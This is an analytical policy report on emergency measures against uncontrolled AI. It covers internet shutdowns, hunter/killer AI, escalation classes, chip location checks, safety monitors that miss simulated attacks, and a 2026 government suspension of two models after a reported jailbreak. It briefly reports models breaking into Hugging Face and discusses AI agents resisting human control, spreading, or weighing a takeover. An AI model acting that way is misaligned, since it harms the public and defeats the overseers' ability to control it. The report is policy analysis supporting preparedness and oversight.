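Vermeer's basic condition is that the pulse must reduce the AI's ability to threaten people by more than it reduces people's ability to respond. In the break-even formula, this means that the harm from justified use, G, must be smaller than the loss the measure prevents, L × R. If G is larger, the measure makes things worse even when the catastrophe is certain. Officials can take this condition for granted with most capabilities, but it is the main question for an electromagnetic pulse.

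A global internet shutdown would be meant to stop a model from spreading and its copies from working together. But financial systems, traffic control, military forces and the control systems of essential infrastructure also depend on the internet. Vermeer expects massive economic harm and significant harm to human well-being unless societies have prepared for a shutdown. The shutdown would probably also be incomplete, because the internet has few central points of failure and many of the organisations that run it are outside the United States. It would only contain the model, so people would still have to find and remove it, and they would have to organise that work without the internet. Vermeer does not quantify the harm, and the national shutdowns whose costs economists have measured were far smaller.

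Specialised AI tools are the most targeted of the three measures. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up processing power to keep it from the rogue model, and "hunter/killer AI", which would search for the model and delete it. These tools would damage physical infrastructure less than a pulse or a shutdown. Vermeer considers them more likely to work, though highly speculative. But they would have to break into other people's machines, and digital vermin would slow down every computer they occupied.

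A hunter/killer AI could also escape control. It may need as much independence as its opponent to win, and the restrictions that keep it obedient may make it too weak. Vermeer would ideally give digital vermin an off switch but treats this as optional, partly because recovery might matter less than stopping the rogue model. Without an off switch, the side effects could last long after the emergency.

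Vermeer concludes that none of the three measures is likely to be reliable, so preventing such a crisis and planning with other countries beforehand are essential. The study deliberately excludes local measures, such as cutting power to one data centre, which Vermeer expects to be better wherever officials can identify the target. It therefore gives no reason to reject a narrow shutdown power, and a government without one might be left with only terrible options.

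### Matching the response to the infrastructure

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers measures from local to global and sorts them into three classes by how much infrastructure they interrupt.

| Class | What the response interrupts | Likely side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Loss of service for that site's customers |
| 1 | Cloud regions, networks or fleets of robots | Severe economic damage, and supply-chain failures if it lasts for days |
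| 2 | Power and production across whole countries | Loss of medical care, food and water, probably for billions of people |

Gruetzemacher expects a sharp jump between Class 0 and Class 1, because an incident too large for one data centre has probably spread to many. Within hours, a government could go from inconveniencing one company's customers to disconnecting a region.

Under the rule Gruetzemacher proposes, a government would move to a more severe class of response once the incident had done roughly as much damage as that response would. This would prevent a $50 billion shutdown over a $1 million incident, but officials need to compare the cost of a response with the damage it can still prevent, which is harder to estimate than the damage already done. If an incident has cost $50 billion and is dying down, a $50 billion shutdown would prevent almost no damage. If it has cost $1 billion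 but will cost $500 billion by next week, waiting for the threshold could be disastrous.

Gruetzemacher also distinguishes circuit breakers from escalation. A circuit breaker automatically stops a process that crosses a preset limit, and it is easy to reset. Stock exchanges halt trading this way during a crash, and nuclear reactors have a similar emergency shutdown. Escalation is a series of deliberate steps. Officials authorise each step at a higher level and keep it in place until they are confident that the threat is over. Circuit breakers suit accidents, such as AI agents interacting too fast for anyone to supervise, because cutting the connection ends the problem. Escalation suits an AI system that is working against human control.

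Circuit breakers may well produce more false activations than escalation, which requires several people to agree, but each does only brief harm if the reset works. A false activation through escalation could last much longer while officials check that nothing dangerous remains. Ten mistaken one-hour halts a year interrupt service for less time than one mistaken order that takes three days to lift. For Class 2, Gruetzemacher considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable because a false alarm would be so destructive. The exception is a breaker with an extreme threshold, for a situation in which people can no longer carry out a response themselves.

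OpenAI has adopted a rule between the two for its own systems, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. When an AI monitor flags an agent's activity as apparently dangerous, staff must pause it unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is reasonable inside one company, where a mistaken pause delays some work. If a government applied the rule to a cloud region, every alarm that staff couldn't show to be false within 30 minutes would cause an outage for thousands of firms. Finer controls reduce the harm from mistaken pauses. Salesforce's MuleSoft, for example, sells a switch that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account.

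Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to disconnect the system by default if they are compromised. This makes sense against a runaway model, but it would also let anyone who wants an outage cause one just by damaging a breaker.

### Making shutdowns less harmful

Perhaps Gruetzemacher's most practical proposal is to prepare society for the side effects of a response. A Class 1 or Class 2 measure would do less harm if supplies of food and medicine were secure and backup power were available. Officials would then be more willing to use the measure when needed, and an AI system considering a takeover would have more reason to expect them to use it. Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, although no state has acted on their work.

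Resilience reduces the harm from both false activation and justified use. It also has few side effects of its own, since measures such as stockpiling antibiotics don't require monitoring private messages. It helps in floods and pandemics too, so the money isn't wasted if an AI crisis never comes. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should also be a core part of national AI strategy for competitive reasons.

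But officials who are more willing to order an outage may do so on weaker evidence. The public as a whole might cope well, while patients on home ventilators or a town that depends on a single supply route could remain as exposed as before and face more outages. Before making a shutdown easier to order, a government should therefore test its backups where failure would be worst. Gruetzemacher doesn't estimate what resilience would cost or how much harm it would prevent.

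### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025. Players acted as members of the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security. In the first half, they faced a fictional cyberattack on vehicles, robots, power systems and water systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

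Fifty people took part. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of current and former officials.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They said an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the US would have to act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. They said a rogue AI would instead require rapid cooperation with China, and they did not think the US could do both. Misidentifying the attacker could therefore do far more harm than an unnecessary shutdown. Gruetzemacher's scheme has a similar problem, because officials choose between circuit breakers and escalation according to whether the incident is an accident or an AI system is resisting control. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework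 does not explain how officials would tell which is happening.

When the players were unsure whether more attacks would follow, they leaned towards aggressive and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. If real officials react the same way, false activation is most likely when they have the least information.

The players considered some measures "no-regret" because they made sense whoever was behind the attack. These included isolating data centres that might be compromised and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Mengesha and colleagues' no-regret rule takes side effects into account, so isolating a data centre could still fail it if a hospital kept its patient records there.

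In all four runs, the players wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it well. They expected emergency measures to have significant social and economic effects but did not know how large, and asked for estimates. In two runs, they discussed the security and civil-rights problems of building shutdown switches into many kinds of connected products. Players in two runs also disagreed about whether to encourage citizens to destroy dangerous machines themselves, since this could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

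Smith and colleagues record no discussion of compensation, of customers abroad who would lose services, or of who would decide that the emergency was over. The design of the exercise may explain these gaps. Two hours left little time to cover recovery, and the threat was real in every run, so the players never had to deal with the aftermath of an unnecessary shutdown.

### Location checks on AI chips

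The US Congress is close to requiring checks on where exported AI chips are. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December 2026 that the Chip Security Act had cleared the last negotiations over including it in the annual defence bill, which had yet to pass. The main aim is to stop smuggling to China, but the same records could help a government work out where a dangerous model might be running. At present, the agency that enforces US export controls has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first sale abroad, an analyst told AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

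The act as drafted would allow facility inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In a signal-based check, a server at a known location sends a message to the chip. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that proves which chip it is, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study by a think tank, treats this method as coarser than satellite positioning.

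| Check | Data it collects | What it could reveal about lawful users | New weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals from chips | The chip's identity and reply times | Rough locations of data centres, and when owners move their chips | Attackers could fake replies or steal a map of sensitive sites |
| Inspections | What an inspector sees and counts | The size, layout and security of a facility | An inspector could leak the details |
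| Company statements | Lists of chips and addresses | Holdings and business partners | Thieves could steal the lists |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Names, owners, headquarters, amount of computing rented | Research and business plans | Thieves could steal the customer records |

None of the three chip checks needs to reveal what a chip is computing or what anyone has asked a chatbot, so most of the loss of privacy falls on organisations. A location check intrudes on individuals far less than monitoring their conversations would. However, Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* notes that the technology can show when a chip is in use as well as where. A competitor could learn from this that a company had begun a large training run.

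Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking could expose sensitive sites to attackers and would burden law-abiding companies while smugglers found ways around it. The companies would also spend time reporting false alarms. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. If a server checked a million chips each week and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would produce 100 false alarms. In practice, these errors would probably come in clusters, because one broken network link could make a whole data centre appear to be missing.

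Chipmakers object more strongly. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* warns that a remote off switch would create a single point of failure, and notes that the company's chips run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems. NVIDIA compares such controls to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip with built-in government access. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, a researcher found a major flaw in the Clipper Chip in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever included it.

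The comparison to the Clipper Chip fits an off switch much better than a location check. That chip gave the government a way to read private communications, whereas a location check based on reply time reveals only a distance. Supporters of the bill also reject off switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* describes the bill as forbidding them, but the clause it quotes only prevents the act from being read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning. A company could still build one, and a later law could require it.

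NVIDIA's warning applies most directly to a different idea. According to Axios, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed in 2024 that chips should stop working without a valid "operating license". If the licensing system failed, lawful users could lose the use of their computers without anyone ordering a shutdown.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's location-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

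Other countries worry about depending on hardware that the US government can track or disable. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes a report that China's cyber regulator had questioned Nvidia about alleged location tracking and remote shutdown in its H20 chips. The questioning took place in the summer of 2025, long before any such requirement became law, so a proposal alone may be enough to damage trust. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, asks whether the rest of the world can accept the risks. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* raises the possibility that foreign buyers will abandon American chips. That would undermine one aim of the bill, since its 2025 draft (Huizenga 2025, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*) mentions winning goodwill by supplying allies with advanced computing.

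The Center for AI Safety Action Fund predicts the opposite effect on trade, because a government that can verify where chips are could safely approve more exports. Both predictions could be right for different buyers. Location checks would help a customer who otherwise couldn't get American chips, but one who could already buy them freely would only lose some privacy.

Several designs would reduce what the checks reveal. CNAS (2025) recommends software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China, so the government would not have to learn its actual location. Semiconductor Engineering describes a design in which chips confirm only that they are still together. This could show that a few chips had been removed from a cluster, without revealing the cluster's address. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund stresses that companies would run the checks, with audits for offline sites. This would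 keep the raw data out of the government's hands, though a court order or theft could still expose it.

Better security can conflict with privacy. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key. They propose identifying chips by small physical differences instead, and their method recognised up to 100% of chips in small-scale tests. But because an owner cannot replace a physical fingerprint the way they can replace a key, the chip could remain traceable through every later sale.

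CSET's *Export Controls* page summarises a cost comparison in which signals were more cost-effective than inspections, and the best system combined signals with a few inspections. This might also be a good compromise for privacy, because few sites would have to let in an inspector.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

Location checks do little about a customer who rents computing power from another country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls cloud access a path of least resistance for buyers who cannot legally import the chips. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for certain shipments to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to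 China* (2026) explains that operators may also need a licence to start serving such a company with chips they already have. The House has passed a separate bill that would let the department require licences for remote access itself.

To follow such rules, an operator has to find out who its customers are, where they are headquartered and roughly how much computing power they use. Much of this is public for a large company, but it may be a trade secret for a start-up, since a sudden rise in rented computing power suggests that a new model is on the way. A researcher with a legitimate reason to stay anonymous, such as one testing a government's own AI systems, might stop renting altogether.

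A location check that wrongly shows a chip as missing leads to an investigation, but a customer whose name resembles that of a banned company may lose access while the provider resolves the mistake. Providers that fear penalties could also find it cheaper to refuse every customer from certain countries, even those the rule permits. The Institute for Security and Technology acknowledges that limits on remote access involve trade-offs between security, innovation, commercial competitiveness and credibility.

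A provider could limit the harm by checking only customers who rent enough computing power to train or run a dangerous model. It could also delete identity documents after verifying them and keep only the result, leaving less for thieves to steal. But deletion makes it harder to investigate a customer later, and people could avoid the check by splitting a large project between several accounts. To detect the splitting, providers would have to share customer data with one another, which would bring back much of the privacy problem.

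Checks on what customers do with computing power are more intrusive than checks on a chip's location or a user's identity, and IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats them as a separate category. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to collect raw evidence of how a cluster uses its computing power, but leaves regulators to decide which uses to allow. A later government could therefore take a system built to detect one dangerous kind of training and use it to look for something else.

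### Untested models and role play

The studies of last-resort measures are not fully independent of one another. Vermeer is also an author of the report on the Robot Insurgency exercise, and Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's study before publication and builds on it. All three works call for preparation before a crisis, but their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

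Even an untested engineering analysis can rule out a measure by showing that the measure depends on a condition that is unlikely to hold. Vermeer argues against the electromagnetic pulse in this way, without needing an exact damage estimate. But a government cannot use such an analysis to estimate how much a regional internet shutdown would cost or how many patients would die.

Role play is better at revealing what officials would want to know than at predicting what they would do. The players had nothing at stake, and RAND's analysts identified the key issues from their own notes. RAND also changed the scenario slightly between runs. A concern that came up in all four runs is worth investigating, but it isn't four times as likely to be justified as one that came up once. Smith and colleagues call their results an initial view and plan further runs in which players may have better tools for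 tracing an attack.

Companies' tests of their own monitoring have a different gap. The two examples here concern whether a monitor catches threats, but to estimate side effects, a government would also need to know how often it raises false alarms. OpenAI says that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But OpenAI had overhauled its response after that incident, so it was testing the system against a case it already knew. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. Axios gives no figure for false alarms.

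Location checks are easier to test than a worldwide internet shutdown. A chipmaker could run the checks for a year on chips whose locations it already knows, count the false alarms and invite outsiders to try to steal the data, but nobody can run a comparable trial of a shutdown.

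## The June 2026 suspension of two AI models by government order

In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led the AI developer Anthropic to switch off two models that customers were already using. Access returned after 19 days. This was the closest thing to a trial of a shutdown, although officials feared that hackers would misuse the models, not that the models would escape.

### The order and its legal basis

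Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a small number of approved organisations could use it, for defensive security work. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen each request. The classifiers diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains.

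At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Such letters impose an export licence requirement on a single company, with immediate effect and no public consultation. The department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Anthropic now needed a licence to give access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

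*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

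Both grounds were untested for this purpose. The department had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for applying a provision about particular countries to every foreigner. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal basis plausible but doubts that it covers remote use. A customer's lawsuit might have settled the question, but the customer dropped it once access returned.

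### Two accounts of the threat

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restriction was necessary. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest version of the government's case the next day in a social media post, described in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards, and that this gave access to the hacking skills of Mythos 5. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" when Amodei refused.

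The partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a second motive, a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic told Semafor that officials had not raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak.

On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as essentially a request to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the technique had turned up only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that when the company tested other models on the same tasks, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability,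 and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5.

These are a company's own tests in a dispute that threatened its main product, but they are specific, and Amazon or the government could repeat them. Officials have offered much less evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the part of the department that assesses models. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the government treated as inadequate in its order, though they may have reached that view only after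 the order was issued.

### What changed before access returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, staff for joint research and a share of its computing power.

On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The letter cited "appropriate safeguards" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Because the technical fix and the promises came at the same time, nobody outside the talks can tell whether the fix alone would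 have been enough to restore access.

### How a rule about foreigners reached everyone

The order did not bar Americans from using either model, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address gives a user's rough location, which is a poor guide to nationality because people may live outside their country of citizenship.

Many requests to a model come from software agents or from companies' own products and internal tools, without a person logging in. A foreign employee or contractor might be behind any of them, as National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains. A source close to Anthropic told Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, that the company had 90 minutes to act. It faced penalties for giving a foreigner access but none for denying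 an American access, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Officials had narrower options, though each had its own requirements:

| Possible order | What it would have required | Who would still have lost access |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the jailbreak by a deadline | Shared evidence and an agreed test of success | Nobody, if the fix came in time |
| Send all coding and security requests to an older model for now | A broader version of the existing classifiers | Programmers and security staff |
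| Exclude customers in named countries | Checks on location and company ownership | Customers there, except those who hid their location |
| Admit only approved organisations | A list, and a procedure for joining it | The general public and most small firms |
| Exclude all foreign nationals, after time to prepare | Identity documents from every user, including the users of customers' products | Foreign nationals, and anyone unwilling to show documents |

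The last option is closest to what Lutnick demanded in his letter, and it would have done the most damage to privacy. It is also poorly suited to the threat, because an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal. Lutnick chose the fourth option for Mythos 5 two weeks later. The first option is roughly how the dispute over Fable 5 ended, except that the model stayed off while Anthropic worked on the fix. The second might have kept most of Fable 5 running, but it is uncertain how quickly Anthropic could have set it up.

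As a more general remedy, Mayer Brown suggests that the department publish the technical thresholds that concern it, so that all developers know in advance which models might need a licence.

### Customers and their fallback models

Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest of its remaining models. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) measured how much the suspension hurt one group of these customers. The group was 297 software developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days and whose work is public on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Hua measured the share of their proposed code changes that went into a project within seven days, and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

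The share was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available than during the suspension. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to +4.3 points, so the true effect could be zero. The developers did not slow down. They proposed an average of 4.8 changes a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

By this measure, Opus 4.8 was a good substitute for these developers, but the measure is crude. In a sample Hua checked, developers had accepted 95% of the changes themselves, and more than nine in ten changes went through even before Fable 5 existed, which left a better model little room to show an advantage. The study also can't detect any extra hours developers spent getting the same result from a weaker model.

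There is even less evidence about companies that had built Fable 5 into a product, and what exists is anecdotal. Legion LegalTech, an American start-up with developers in Canada, was adding the model to software that drafts and manages legal cases. It sued the government, claiming that each day of the order disrupted its product and operations. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* pointed out that the model had been available for little more than three days. A perfectly enforced nationality rule would probably still have hurt Legion, because its Canadian developers would have lost access.

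Some of the harm continued after the order ended. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. In the two weeks after access returned, 27% of the code changes from Hua's group named Fable 5, down from 82% before the suspension. The extra refusals may have put some developers off, but Anthropic also limited how much subscribers could use the model, and other developers may have been content with Opus 4.8.

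Anthropic's losses are even harder to establish. The research firm FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%, but this is a forecast of the order's effect rather than a measurement.

### Foreign staff and security teams

US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Employees who were neither citizens nor permanent residents therefore needed a licence to use a model they might have helped to build. Rozenshtein warns that such a rule can lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worries the government.

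*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) claims that the ban shut out most of the engineers at American AI laboratories, because up to 70% of the technical staff at the leading ones are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, because the order applied to only one company and did not cover the many foreign-born engineers who are citizens or permanent residents. There are no public figures for how many employees lost access or how much work they lost.

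Nearly 150 security specialists objected on different grounds in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They called the controls a unilateral disarmament of Western defenders, according to the summary in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. They reasoned that defenders obey such an order while attackers use whatever they can get.

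Suspending Mythos 5 probably caused a much greater loss than suspending Fable 5, which already passed many security questions to a weaker model. Organisations that defend power grids or banks had access to Mythos 5 because it could find flaws that other tools missed, and they went without it for two weeks. Some of those flaws may have stayed unfixed for longer as a result. But neither the open letter nor the press reports identify an attack that succeeded because of the suspension.

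### Allied governments and domestic AI

Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Emmanuel Macron, the French president, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it disappeared. Nolan, who reported the remark, mentions no harm to a patient, and three days is a short time to become dependent on a model.

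Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny other countries its GPS signal in a crisis, and that possibility alone led Europe, Russia and China to build their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Few states could do the same for frontier AI, since two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind it. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend cheaper protection, such as guarantees of access and models that a country can download and run on its own machines.

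Z.ai, a Chinese competitor, released a downloadable model the day after the order and promoted its borderless access, and Sakana, a Japanese competitor, advertised a model free of the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser present these releases as responses to the order. The marketing may have been a response, but Z.ai can't have developed a frontier model overnight. They also report that Chinese downloadable models rose from under 2% of the traffic on one large platform in late 2024 to about 61% among its top models in 2026. That growth was under way long before the June order.

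CEPA, a think tank, asserts that European and Asian customers now look to less erratic suppliers. A rise in contracts moving abroad after June, relative to the earlier trend, would be much better evidence of this than statements by politicians, many of whom already favoured domestic AI.

### Bargaining after the order

Once officials have used a shutdown power, they can put pressure on a company without using it again. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved. It did so at the government's request and under protest, according to *The Law of Stop*. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the review process in the president's order of 2 June. That process is formally voluntary, but an administration official told Axios in June that any future model as capable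 as Mythos would have to go through the government before release.

Some of this may be good for safety, since earlier government testing could find a jailbreak before millions of people have the model. But in the 26 June letter Lutnick kept the right to adjust the licence requirements, so Anthropic was negotiating with a department that could reimpose them. A company in that position may also agree to things that have little to do with safety.

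Fear of another order could make AI companies less willing to release models or share information with the government. The technology analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might think twice before releasing its next model. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that companies might become less open with the government about what their models can do. Both are predictions, and the second would be difficult to check because officials don't know what a company withholds.

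### The case for the order and the case against it

Anthropic's own statements provide much of the case for the order. The company describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. It also expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. An official who saw a working jailbreak on 11 June could not be sure how many of those abilities it unlocked. Waiting might have allowed irreversible attacks, while officials could lift a suspension within weeks, as they did. If Sacks is right, they had also tried a milder request first.

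Critics reply that the order removed almost none of the risk that Amazon had demonstrated. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker could get the same help from Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale, or from a Chinese model that the order did not cover. R in the break-even formula would then be close to zero for that technique. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards also does not explain why approved defenders had to lose Mythos 5, which had deliberately been given to them with fewer safeguards. The reported suspicion of Chinese access to Mythos would explain it better, but the evidence for that suspicion is not public.

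The procedure had few checks on error. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally review licence applications, did not have to approve the letter. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had tested other models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

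Some critics suspect that the order was a misuse of power rather than a mistake. Anthropic was already in court over its dispute with the Pentagon, whose head, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied that the dispute and the order were connected. The later request to OpenAI is some evidence against a grudge, since it suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general. On the public evidence, a short suspension of Fable 5 would have been defensible as a precaution, but a worldwide rule based on nationality and covering both models went well beyond what the jailbreak could justify.

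### Applying the case to a catastrophe

Anthropic chose to comply, and did so within hours because both models ran on computers it could control. The suspension therefore provides very little evidence about whether a government could stop a model that has copied itself elsewhere, or one that anyone can download.

The suspension affected Hua's developers only mildly because they had a close substitute. In a real emergency, officials might have to stop every model with the same dangerous ability, including the substitute. They might also have to stop a model that hospitals and banks had relied on for a year rather than three days. Either could harm customers far more. But relations with allies might suffer less if the danger were obvious and their governments had seen the evidence.

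The suspension's spread from foreigners to everyone is more likely to recur, because it came from a short deadline, one-sided penalties and a lack of information about users, all of which could also be present when the threat is large. A government that wants particular users, such as hospitals, to keep access in an emergency needs to agree with developers beforehand on who those users are and how to keep them connected.

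## Measured economic costs of shutdowns, screening and export controls

The June 2026 suspension is a poor guide to the cost of a wider shutdown, but economists know more about other drastic measures, such as cutting off the internet, screening every airline passenger's luggage and banning sales to foreign companies. Each responds to a threat, such as an uprising or a terrorist attack, that also does economic damage, so researchers estimating a measure's side effects have to separate the harm it does from the harm the threat does.

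### Deliberate internet shutdowns

*The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*, the best-known yearly estimate, published by Top10VPN, puts the loss to the world economy at $19.7 billion, including $11.9 billion in Russia. Governments imposed 212 major outages in 28 countries that year, totaling 120,095 hours. A little under half of those hours were complete blackouts, and most of the rest were blocks on social media.

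Top10VPN works out where each outage happened and how long it lasted, then enters these details in NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool*, an online calculator. The calculator uses formulas from the Brookings Institution and from CIPESA, an African organisation that studies technology policy. The Brookings formula roughly multiplies a country's daily output by the share that depends on the internet, the share of people affected and the number of days. Its first application, to 81 shutdowns in 19 countries, gave an estimated loss of at least $2.4 billion in the year to June 2016, according to CircleID (2016).

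Uganda's government cut off the internet for 101 hours around an election in January 2026. Top10VPN put the cost at $3.8 million a day, or $16 million in all, according to Eco-Business' *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026). The total is simply the daily rate multiplied by 4.2 days, so it treats each day as equally costly, although a shop can cope with one day without card payments more easily than four.

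NetBlocks estimates the cost with a formula, without observing any actual losses. The formula overstates the cost if customers delay purchases by a few days or get around the block. It understates the cost if foreign investors stay away for years, and it leaves out harms that do not reduce output, such as a family's fear when it cannot reach a relative. NetBlocks calls the results "rough estimates", and the latest update it lists, from November 2021, uses economic data for 2020.

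The total also depends on how Top10VPN counts. It adds up overlapping outages separately, so it records 37,166 hours of disruption for Russia in a year of 8,760 hours. About $3.7 billion of the Russian loss, almost a fifth of the world total, comes from one restriction that let through only the first 16 kilobytes of data from many Western websites. Top10VPN calls this figure a "high-level approximation". The total excludes Russia's bans of 2022 because Top10VPN stops counting a social media block after a year.

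TechRadar's *Government-imposed internet shutdowns cost over $7 billion in 2024* quoted Top10VPN's original count of 88,788 hours of shutdowns for 2024. Top10VPN has since lowered the count to 70,451 hours but still gives the same cost, $7.69 billion. Its claim that disruption rose by 70% in 2025 relies on the lower count, and the rise would be 35% with the original one.

Top10VPN reviews virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around blocks, and advises readers of its report to install one. NetBlocks launched its calculator as a tool for "data-driven advocacy" against shutdowns. Both organisations benefit from high figures, which is a reason to look for estimates made in other ways. Their figures could still be right, and anyone can check them because the formulas are public.

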